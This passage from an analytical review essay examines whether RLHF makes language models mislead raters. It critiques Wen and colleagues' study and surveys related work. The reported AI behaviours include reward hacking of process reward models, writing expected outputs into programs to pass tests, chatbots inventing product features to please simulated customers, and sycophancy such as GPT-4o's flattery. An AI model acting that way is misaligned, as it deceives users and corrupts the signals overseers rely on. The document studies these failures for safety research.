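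This contradicts a sentence in their summary, which attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information. The information was missing again, but accuracy did not fall, so the change of model or the new prompts must also have mattered. They did not test these separately. If the checker still marked invented quotations in this run, which they don't specify, it could have discouraged fabrication even without the story.

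Their definition also excludes the pattern in Wen and colleagues' main result, where approval rose while correctness stayed flat. A reward that rises while accuracy stays near 50% fits that pattern too, and Chandna and colleagues note that the reward increased in all the runs they plot. The ablated policy might have misled people as much as the original did, but no one has rated its answers to find out.

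They did not repeat the human evaluations, so the study has no human ratings. They also did not repeat the run with the task-specific reward, though they see no reason why it would avoid the same problems. Each run with full stories took eight large graphics processors about three days, and they could do only one at a time, so the study has one repaired run and one ablation, both with the general reward.

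Chandna and colleagues also only inspected the programming task and did not retrain a model. The task's code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which affected roughly 30% or 35% of them, depending on the count, and it also limited programs to 384 tokens. A policy that risks losing reward when a program exceeds the limit might learn to write denser code, which could explain some of the unreadable programs. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if this accounted for most of the effect. The trained model is publicly available in the repository *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, so other researchers could have people judge its programs again.

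### The reply, and what the paper disclosed

In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues describe their study as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study its effects. They say they made the reward flawed on purpose but did not intend the deception, because they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They add that intentionality is a spectrum, and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

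They defend withholding the story as a simulation of real supervision, since people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document. Earlier studies of debate between models also withheld the passage from the judge. They defend shortening the stories by saying that popular training software commonly truncates text, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still face the problem.

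The defense of the reward model is partly convincing. The raters in this experiment could barely check the passage, so a reward model that can't check it at all roughly reproduces their weakness, though less closely than the paper suggests. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward had no time limit. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the debate study that supplied those judgments had help this reward model lacked, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

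It doesn't help with the shortened stories at all. Raters' lack of time is a reason to limit the information given to the judge, but not the information given to the policy. The reply's term "model organism" is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, which described its pipeline as standard and contrasted itself with earlier work that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked".

Chandna and colleagues also claim that the paper never mentions the truncation or the limited information. They appear to be right about the truncation. The claim is too strong for the task-specific reward model, because a table of training data in the paper's appendix lists that model's input as the question, the answer options, the answer and the argument, but not the passage.

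A reader could easily have missed the significance of this. The same table lists the policy's input during reinforcement learning as only the question and answer options, although the code also supplied the beginning of the story, so the missing passage looks like an abbreviation in both places. For the general reward model, the table lists the Chatbot Arena data it was trained on but not the input it received when scoring answers about stories. The paper therefore disclosed one of the omissions, in a form few readers would have recognized, and did not disclose the others.

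### What remains of the reading result

Without the story, a policy can only guess. If it got all the answerable questions right (roughly 13%) and guessed the rest, it would be right about 57% of the time. The starting model was at about 52%, so ideal training could have added only around 5 points, unless the wording of the questions gave some answers away. If the $R^*$ run used the same shortened stories, its rise in correctness is also less puzzling, because a small rise was possible and $R^*$ would have rewarded using any helpful clue in the wording.

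The covariance identity explains why the other rewards didn't even achieve that. A reward model without the story barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so the covariance between reward and correctness is close to zero. It could even be slightly negative, because the wrong choice in each pair was the one that had tempted the most people. The covariance between reward and persuasiveness was probably large. Training in these conditions could therefore make answers more persuasive but could hardly make them more correct.

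The flat correctness in the reading task was therefore close to inevitable, so it is not evidence that RLHF favors persuasion when a policy could also improve by being right. In the repaired run, the policy could earn reward by being right, and it did. These results remove most of the support for Wen and colleagues' claim about a standard pipeline.

The human verdicts themselves are unaffected. The raters had the full passage and a financial reason to find errors, and after training they approved about 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers. Habits learned from a judge without the passage therefore worked on people who had it, which was not obvious in advance. Outside this experiment, approval may also reward a confident invention over an honest "I don't know" when a model answers from documents it has only partly read, or about facts that neither it nor its raters can check.

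### Which claims about the policy survive

The evidence from both tasks supports the claim that raters missed a larger share of the model's wrong answers after training. For reading, the claim holds for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but the set-up made the result so likely that it can't be generalized to policies with access to the facts. The evidence for programming is stronger because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward measured a real part of correctness. Nobody has tested whether the result disappears when the policy and the grader get the full text.

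Neither task provides good evidence of targeting. The prompts contained no information about who would judge the answer or how, so the policy had nothing to condition on except the question. In the reading task, the code cut nearly all the stories to the same size, which largely hid their original length from the policy, so it couldn't have invented evidence selectively for passages that were too long to check. It might have invented evidence more often when the excerpt didn't contain the answer, but that would show sensitivity to gaps in its own information rather than the rater's.

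In the programming task, the reward already relied on simple tests, as the raters did, so the policy did not have to adapt to a weakness that was absent from its training. In the reading task, the raters had more information than the reward model, but the policy's persuasive habits still worked on them. Only the probes bear on whether the policy had a goal of its own, and their failure is compatible with any account of the policy. The most natural interpretation of both tasks is that training favored answers that looked right to a judge who could not see what was wrong with them. Reweighting the starting model's answers might have produced much the same increase in false positives, but Wen and colleagues did not compare their trained models with this baseline.

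## What have other training runs shown?

Wen and colleagues measured approval only before and after training, and in their reading task the policy lacked most of the facts it needed. Other studies have followed training more closely or used policies that had the facts. Most of these studies replaced the human raters with a model, so interpreting each result requires knowing whose verdicts the researchers collected and what they compared them with.

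### When people reject what the reward model likes

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, using RLHF on comparisons made by paid labelers. To find out how far they could optimize the reward model's score, they varied the KL penalty to produce policies at several levels of optimization. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the original posters' own.

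Labelers preferred summaries from lightly optimized policies to those from the starting model. As optimization increased, their preference fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model favored the summaries that people liked less. One policy had moved 250 nats from the starting model, whereas picking the best of 60,000 answers corresponds to a move of about 10 nats. Gao and colleagues later found a similar rise and fall when they used a model in place of the labelers.

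This gap is between the reward model's scores and the labelers' judgments. The labelers noticed that the summaries had become worse, so the result is not evidence that optimization fools people.

Stiennon and colleagues also describe an earlier summarization project in which labelers' ratings often differed from the researchers' more careful judgments. The labelers liked summaries that copied text from the post, and they gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their own labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room and commented regularly on their work. These labelers agreed with the researchers in 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

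Better instructions can apparently remove some persistent rater error. But we can't tell from an overall agreement rate whether labelers and researchers still agreed about the most heavily optimized summaries, which may have contained errors that nobody had seen when the instructions were written.

A measure can also stop predicting human preferences when nobody optimizes for it. ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference, agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50%, the level of chance, for summaries from the policies trained with human feedback. The reward model still agreed with labelers on 62% of comparisons between those summaries.

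### Rewards near the maximum, accuracy near zero

In mathematics, researchers can track correctness throughout training without paying graders, because each problem has a known answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. The reward came from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They did one training run with each of two process reward models and tracked reward and accuracy throughout.

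With a reward model called Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With one called Qwen, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with only a sentence saying it would solve it step by step. Qwen identifies the first wrong step and scores a solution by its worst one, so it had no wrong step to penalize in answers that made no mathematical claims.

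Tiwari and colleagues also tested how much of the Skywork policy's gain came from style by having its solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The starting model's average was 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. They attribute the other 57% to content, though that content wasn't necessarily correct, since reward can rise with elaborate reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

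The stagnant accuracy is less surprising given that a policy that almost never solves a problem gives selection almost no correct solutions to favor. The shortened stories similarly gave Wen and colleagues' reading policy little chance to be right. A stronger policy might have improved under the same reward models. No human rated these solutions either. A person would immediately reject the empty sentence that Qwen scored highly, but the long, flawed solutions that Skywork favored might convince someone in a hurry.

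*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* tracks a reward and an independent measure of performance during ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, again without human raters. The two diverged at different times. In the sycophancy setting, reward and true performance rose together for much of training before separating. In a setting where the policy could gain reward by writing longer answers, performance peaked early and then declined. In programming, the two separated abruptly once the policy learned to exploit visible tests, for example by writing the expected outputs directly into the program.

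A study can't distinguish these histories by comparing only the first and last checkpoints, and if it stops early it could miss the split, as it would have in the sycophancy setting.

According to the paper's text, true performance in programming collapsed below that of the starting model, but in the main results, the share of programs passing hidden tests rose for all three policies. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 31.6% to 37.1%, while the share of programs that gamed the tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9%. The text and the results could both be right if the paper's curve for "true performance" also penalizes gaming, but the passing rates don't support a collapse in correctness.

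The checkpoints also showed a growing minority of answers that received high reward but produced internal activations in the reward model unlike those for answers people had preferred. This minority reached 26% of answers for sycophancy, 40% for length and 42% for programming. We would expect this pattern if selection were making one kind of answer more common and leaving the others unchanged. But the activations come from the reward model, so we can't use them to determine whether people would approve of these answers.

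### Sycophancy does not always rise

Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily make every form of sycophancy worse. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) first looked for the source of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. GPT-4 labeled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a regression estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

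They then optimized answers against the preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. This fits the covariance identities, since optimizing a reward that favors both truth and agreement can increase sycophancy on some kinds of question and reduce it on others.

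Sharma and colleagues measured how much truthfulness was lost by using an ordinary preference model. They compared it with a second version, which was the same model without retraining but with an added passage in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Best-of-n sampling returned more truthful answers with the second version. Those answers must therefore have been among the samples already, and the ordinary preference model had ranked others above them. Selection alone reduced truthfulness here, without any policy learning about its raters.

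The study compared a preference model with tests of truthfulness and sycophancy. It did not collect new human ratings as optimization increased, so it did not measure approval in the sense needed here.

Some of its tests are also hard to interpret as measures of a wish to please. One asks a question, challenges the answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and records whether the model gives in. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the rate of changed answers mixes how far a challenge moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer. If a challenge divides the odds on the original answer by 4.5, a model that was 60% sure drops to 25% and changes its answer, while one that was 90% sure drops to 67% and keeps it, even though the challenge moved both equally. The paper finds that training after the initial training on text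 changes how firmly models hold their answers much more than how far a challenge moves them, so changes in this rate during that training may have little to do with deference.

### A shop assistant that has the facts

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a policy that, unlike Wen and colleagues' reading policy, could have reported the truth. The policy is a chatbot that advises a customer who wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot is given a table of the features and prices of three products, which sometimes leaves a feature unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask.

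Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. After each conversation, it decided what to buy, if anything, and judged the service. The researchers trained the chatbot on 10,000 of these judgments. They measured satisfaction on a five-point scale, converted it to a range from −1 to 1, and compared it with the usefulness of the purchase. Usefulness was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

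During training, satisfaction rose steadily and usefulness fell sharply. At the end of one run with a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, satisfaction was 0.97, close to the maximum, and usefulness was −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. The pattern was the same for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

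These results make it much harder to blame the gap on information missing from the policy's prompt. But the customer couldn't check any claim before rating the conversation, so an invented feature could raise the rating as much as a real one. This is a more extreme version of the problem facing a rater who has three minutes to judge a long passage. The useful evidence is that one curve rose while the other fell, since the two scales measure different things and the difference between 0.97 and −0.71 can't be read as a number of percentage points.

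The effect spread a little beyond shopping. On HaluEval, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a text contains made-up information, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% on question answering and from 58% to 51% on summaries. It hardly changed on dialogues. The feedback training included none of these tasks, so a calculation that reweights the answers to each prompt separately would not have predicted the change.

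### Feedback after the outcome

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to timing. A customer who rates a conversation immediately is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Their remedy is to show the customer a simulated outcome first, for example by revealing that the television doesn't have 8K resolution. Training then uses the rating that the customer gives with hindsight. In simplified form, the two ratings estimate

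$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as what the television can really do, and $U(s)$ is how useful the customer's decision is in that state. The belief $b$ is what the customer thinks after the conversation. The distribution $P$ comes from a simulator that doesn't take the conversation as input. A false claim can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by changing $b$ alone, but it can raise $V_{\text{later}}$ only if it leads the customer to a better decision.

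Some consequences take longer to appear. If the customer sees the first $N$ steps and each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the part they haven't seen can change the comparison between two conversations by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible results of a single step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a range of 1, this bound is 9 with no hindsight and about 0.05 after 50 steps. A shopper usually learns enough after one step, but someone who asked for career advice might not. The bound also assumes that the outcomes shown are accurate.

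With hindsight, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot ended training with a usefulness of 0.18 instead of −0.71. Satisfaction was 0.41, lower than before, presumably because customers sometimes heard that no product suited them. The simulator didn't have to be very good, since usefulness still reached 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes.

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with hindsight. They rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

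| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots similar immediate ratings, even though the two training methods produced very different usefulness. These ratings were significantly correlated with usefulness for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the other one. This is a gap between human raters and an independent standard, and the policy had access to the facts. However, the study did not include the starting model or any intermediate checkpoint, so it doesn't show how people's approval changed during training.

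### Claims that contradict the model's own answers

A chatbot that recommends the wrong television may have misread the table, or it may have read the table correctly and told the customer something else. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in *Machine Bullshit*. The paper uses the chatbots from *RLHS*, so it examines the same training more closely and is not an independent replication.

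The researchers changed the product table so that the cheapest product had the requested feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. A language model read each conversation and recorded whether the chatbot had claimed that the feature was present. The results table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter chatbot made this claim. Its last column gives the calculated rate for best-of-9, assuming that an answer claiming the feature always beats one that doesn't.

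| The feature was | Before training | After training | Best-of-9 from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | nearly 100% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 88% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 68% |

With the three cases weighted equally, correct reports fell from 71% to 44%. The last column, which assumes no new behavior, comes close to the trained chatbot's results. If 11.8% of the starting model's answers falsely claim the feature, the chance that nine answers include at least one such claim is $1 - 0.882^9$, or 68%. Fairly mild selection by customers who like good news could therefore account for the increase in false claims.

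That calculation assumes that the starting model might make the false claim in any of the conversations, rather than always in the same 12%. Sampling the starting model repeatedly on each conversation would test this, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

To measure what the chatbot "believed", the researchers asked it about the feature in a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability $p$ that it gave to the statement being true. They compared this with $y$, which is 1 if the chatbot explicitly claimed that the statement was true and 0 if it claimed the opposite. Their Bullshit Index is

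$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. An index near 1 means that what the chatbot claims has little to do with its multiple-choice answers. An index near 0 means that the two are closely related, which would also be true of a chatbot that consistently claimed the opposite of what it believed. The sign of $r$ distinguishes honesty from lying.

Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. This result is stronger evidence than a higher false positive rate because it suggests that many of the false claims weren't mistakes. It meets the condition, discussed earlier, that a deceptive system must not behave as though the false statement were true.

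It still doesn't show targeting. Every simulated customer was equally unable to see the features, so the chatbot had no reason to learn which customers would fail to notice a fabrication. The difference between its answers may also have an ordinary explanation. Feedback training rewarded conversations with customers and never included multiple-choice questions, so it could have changed how the chatbot talks to customers without changing how it answers those questions. The measured belief is itself an answer to a question, and the chatbot may not use it when talking to a customer.

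The paper also reports increases in subtler forms of misleading language, such as paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression (for example, praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks). In the shopping task, a language-model judge found 57.8% more paltering after training, and each instance did almost twice as much harm to the customer's decision. But people hardly agreed on which answers contained these subtler forms (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The false claims about features are more convincing evidence, because anyone can check them against the table.

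### Annotators and users

Stiennon and colleagues' study used annotators, who are paid to judge answers to other people's questions. Developers can instruct and test them, and stop using those who do badly. Users judge answers to their own questions, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and nobody tells them what to reward. The users who give feedback may also not be typical of those who don't.

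Unlike annotators, users know what they meant by the question and may later find out whether the advice worked. But they often rate an answer before they find out, as the simulated shoppers did. They may also enjoy hearing that their poem is good or that they were right in an argument, while an annotator has less reason to care. This is a difference of degree, since Sharma and colleagues found that annotators' choices also favored agreement with the user. Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users suggest a further risk, that a policy may learn to treat some users differently.

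An OpenAI update shows how the two kinds of judgment can conflict. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

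Before the release, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later considered this the wrong decision.

The experts were right about the problem, but neither account includes measurements of approval and correctness at successive checkpoints. The update also combined several changes, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the users' ratings. The episode does show that approval depends on who is rating. A policy trained on users' ratings may look fine to users and worse to annotators, because the two groups make different persistent errors. Researchers who report an approval–correctness gap therefore need to say whose approval they measured.

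### Which gaps widened

The table lists what each study compared. "Truth" means the study's independent standard, even where that standard is imperfect.

| Study | Who or what rated | Standard | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reward model | Labelers' preferences | Several policies at increasing KL | Gap between reward model and raters widened |
| Sharma and colleagues | Preference model | Tests of sycophancy and truthfulness | During reinforcement learning and at increasing n | Mixed: some forms of sycophancy rose, others fell |
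| Liang and colleagues, *RLHS*, training | Simulated customers | Usefulness of the purchase | Throughout training | Gap between simulated raters and truth widened, but hindsight greatly reduced it |
| Liang and colleagues, *RLHS*, human study | 200 people | Usefulness of the purchase | Two finished chatbots | Similar approval, very different usefulness; no starting model |
| Liang and colleagues, *Machine Bullshit* | Simulated evaluators | Product table; multiple-choice answers | Before and after training | Satisfaction rose while claims became less accurate |
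| *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* | Reward models | Sycophancy tests, reference summaries, hidden program tests | Throughout training | Gap between reward model and truth widened, at different times in each setting |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Process reward models | Answers to competition problems | Throughout training | Gap between reward model and truth widened |
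| OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o | Users and expert testers | None | Before one release | Users and experts disagreed |

The gap between a reward model and some better standard widened in most of these runs. There is much less evidence about human raters. Stiennon and colleagues collected human ratings at several levels of optimization, but used them as the standard. The human study in *RLHS* had both ratings and an independent standard, but only for finished chatbots. Of the runs described so far, only those of Wen and colleagues have both human ratings and ground truth for the same policy at more than one point in training, and they have just two points.

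## How can measurement create or hide a widening gap?

Wen and colleagues measured each change in approval on 250 questions. In a sample that small, chance can make a gap seem to widen or hide one that has widened. Changes in the wrong answers, the answer key or the raters can do the same even in a large sample.

### Sampling error

Suppose researchers score each answer +1 if the rater wrongly approved it, −1 if the rater wrongly rejected it, and 0 if the rater judged it correctly. The average score is the gap. Its variance is the share of misjudged answers minus the square of the gap, which is usually small enough to ignore (a gap of 10 points subtracts only 0.01). Wen and colleagues' raters misjudged about 45% of answers, averaged over all three runs and both checkpoints, so the variance is about 0.45. With 250 answers per checkpoint and two independent samples, the change in the gap has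 a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.45 + 0.45}{250}} = 0.06$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 percentage points, in each direction, so a measured increase of 10 points would be compatible with no change.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the sample size that a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each checkpoint needs

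$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.9}{\delta^2}$$

answers. For a change of 5 points, $n$ is about 2,800. At three minutes per verdict, rating two checkpoints would take about 280 hours, nearly twice as long as all the human judgment in Wen and colleagues' study.

Researchers can reduce this number by giving both checkpoints the same questions. Some questions mislead raters whichever checkpoint answers them, and subtracting the two scores on each question removes this shared effect. If the two checkpoints' scores have correlation $\rho$, pairing multiplies the variance of the change by $1-\rho$.

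| Correlation between the two scores | 95% interval with 250 questions | Questions needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±11.8 points | 2,830 |
| 0.3 | ±9.8 points | 1,980 |
| 0.5 | ±8.3 points | 1,410 |
| 0.7 | ±6.4 points | 850 |

(In his own worked example, Miller has a correlation of 0.5 reducing the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half. That lowers the 969 questions he calculates for detecting a 3-point difference to about 730.)

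Wen and colleagues did use the same questions for both checkpoints, but they don't report this correlation. Without pairing, the intervals for their three runs would be about ±12 points for each reading run and ±11 for programming. Since correctness barely changed, the gap grew by roughly as much as approval. The 14.3-point rise in programming exceeds its interval even without any help from pairing. The 9.4-point rise with the general reward needs a correlation of at least 0.35 or so, and the 6.0-point rise with the task-specific reward needs nearly 0.8, which seems unlikely when different people judge the two answers. (These are rough figures, because they ignore the reweighting of the verdicts.)

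The rise in the false positive rate is much better established. The rate rose by 18 to 24 points, and with about 100 wrong answers per checkpoint, the interval on that rise is around ±13 points. The significance tests that Wen and colleagues report are for the raters' error rate, which can rise without changing the gap if wrong approvals and wrong rejections increase together.

All these calculations treat the verdicts as independent, but verdicts on questions about the same passage, or by the same rater, usually aren't. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that standard errors allowing for this were about three times as large as those that assume independence. Suppose ten raters judge 25 answers each, and two scores from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1. The 250 verdicts are then about as informative as 74 independent ones. If each rater judges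 equally many answers from both checkpoints, however, a rater's general leniency doesn't affect the measured change between them.

Collecting several answers to each question can also help when questions with trustworthy answer keys are scarce. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference by nearly half. If the limit is the number of verdicts researchers can pay for, it is better to use them on new questions, because a second answer to the same question can't reduce the error caused by variation between questions.

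Few studies of language models report this kind of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The errors that remain

A larger sample doesn't help if the wrong answers at the later checkpoint are of a different kind. As a model improves, it usually stops making easy mistakes first, and the remaining ones are harder for people to catch. The false positive rate can then rise even if training doesn't reward the model for fooling raters.

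Suppose raters approve 80% of right answers, 10% of easy errors and 60% of subtle errors. At the first checkpoint, 40 of 100 answers are right, 40 contain easy errors and 20 contain subtle ones. By a later checkpoint, the model has learned to avoid 30 of the easy errors.

| Checkpoint | Right / easy / subtle | Wrong answers approved | False positive rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 / 40 / 20 | 16 | 27% | +8 |
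| Later | 70 / 10 / 20 | 13 | 43% | −1 |
| Later, with more convincing subtle errors | 70 / 10 / 20 | 19 | 63% | +5 |

In the second row, the false positive rate has risen by 17 points, although raters approve fewer wrong answers in total and subtle errors have become no more common or convincing. In the last row, raters approve 90% of subtle errors, so these errors have become much more deceptive. But the gap is still smaller than at the first checkpoint because the model makes fewer mistakes, so a researcher who tracked only the gap would miss the problem.

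This resembles the earlier selection examples, except that plain errors disappear because the model has learned the right answers, not because raters rejected them. That learning could happen in training without raters.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for getting the final answer right. They showed solutions from the starting model and two later checkpoints to people who had 45 seconds to decide whether each was correct. The later the checkpoint, the slower and less accurate people were. The model had begun to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

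Kirchner and colleagues showed raters equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each checkpoint, so the drop in the raters' accuracy didn't come from the model being right more often. But they left out problems on which a checkpoint's solutions were all right or all wrong. A stronger checkpoint's wrong solutions come only from problems it still fails, which are probably harder. The drop was largest on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, so it may reflect both harder problems and worse writing. The published figures combine right and wrong solutions, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from raters approving wrong ones.

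A further run shows that greater accuracy doesn't have to make solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded solutions for being correct and for convincing a much smaller model trained to detect wrong ones. People judged the resulting solutions about as accurately as they judged the starting model's, though the model solved fewer problems than the one trained for correctness alone.

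To find out how much of a rise in the false positive rate comes from improvement, researchers can train a second policy on true correctness and have the same raters judge it, preferably at a checkpoint with similar accuracy. Wen and colleagues ran such a control with $R^*$, and its false positive rate rose much less than in the runs with ordinary rewards. The ordinary runs also barely changed correctness, so a drop in easy mistakes is a poor explanation for the rise in their false positive rate.

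### Questions that both checkpoints get wrong

Wen and colleagues measure the false positive rate only on questions that both checkpoints got wrong, so it can't rise merely because the model has learned to answer easy questions.

Using a fixed set of questions doesn't keep the errors the same. A program that used to fail on ordinary inputs may now fail only on rare ones, and both versions count as wrong. Suppose raters approve 10% of programs that fail on ordinary inputs and 60% of those that fail only on rare inputs. If the second group grows from 30% to 60% of wrong programs, the false positive rate rises from 25% to 40%, because the wrong programs are closer to correct and therefore harder to catch.

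Wen and colleagues publish four pairs of wrong programs with the share of official tests that each passed. The trained model's program passed more tests than the starting model's in two pairs and fewer in the other two. The average share of tests passed by each model's wrong programs would show whether the trained model's were generally closer to correct, which four hand-picked examples can't. Researchers could then compare false positive rates among wrong programs that pass a similar share. For prose answers, experts could grade how serious each error is without knowing which checkpoint wrote the answer.

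The restriction also excludes questions that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards. If training replaces correct answers with convincing false ones, as it did for the simulated shoppers, the comparison leaves out these new errors. Researchers should therefore also report the false positive rate on all wrong answers, with separate figures for new errors.

### Approval without optimization against raters

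Approval can also rise while correctness falls in training that uses no ratings. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers, using conversations people had posted online and other public collections. The models learned to reproduce example text through ordinary supervised training, with no reward model and no rounds of trial and feedback.

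About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The imitators had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 classified 57% of the original model's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 98–99% after imitation. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, and the imitator up to 81% of the time. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time missed factual errors in confident, well-organized answers.

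This shows that a model can acquire a persuasive style without having its own answers rated. Raters' preferences may still have mattered, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human feedback and the imitators copied the resulting style. The study also measured approval and accuracy on different prompts, so subtracting one from the other would not give an approval–correctness gap.

A study of RLHF can control for this effect by adding a policy trained on well-written example answers, with no feedback on its own answers. If new raters approve that policy's wrong answers as often as the RLHF policy's, the increase can occur without optimization against ratings.

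Part of the fall in accuracy may be an artifact of the scoring. An answer counted as right only if it exactly matched a reference, so a model that has learned to chat could be marked wrong for adding words to a correct answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational training data and the format of the tests. When they trained on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs instead, the larger model's accuracy rose to 27%.

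### When the answer key is wrong

Tests for computer programs have similar problems, though they may seem more reliable. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a model's fix counts as correct only if it passes tests that the model can't see. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

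In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct fix need not have. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. The audit also wasn't designed to find tests that are too lenient, which would be more common among the problems that o3 solved.

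An answer key that rejects correct answers makes raters look too generous, and the distortion grows as the model improves. Suppose the key wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, while raters approve 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 40 of 100 answers are right at the first checkpoint, the key marks 64 as wrong, including 4 that are correct. Raters approve about 21 of the 64, so their false positive rate appears to be 33%. If 90 answers are right at the second checkpoint, the key marks 19 as wrong, including 9 that are correct, and the apparent rate is 54%. The true rate is 30% both times. The key's errors also make the gap between approval and correctness look 4 points too large at the first checkpoint and 9 points too large at the second.

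An answer key that accepts wrong answers can hide a widening gap. If its tests miss the same bugs that raters miss, a program with such a bug counts as both correct and approved, so the gap doesn't appear in the data.

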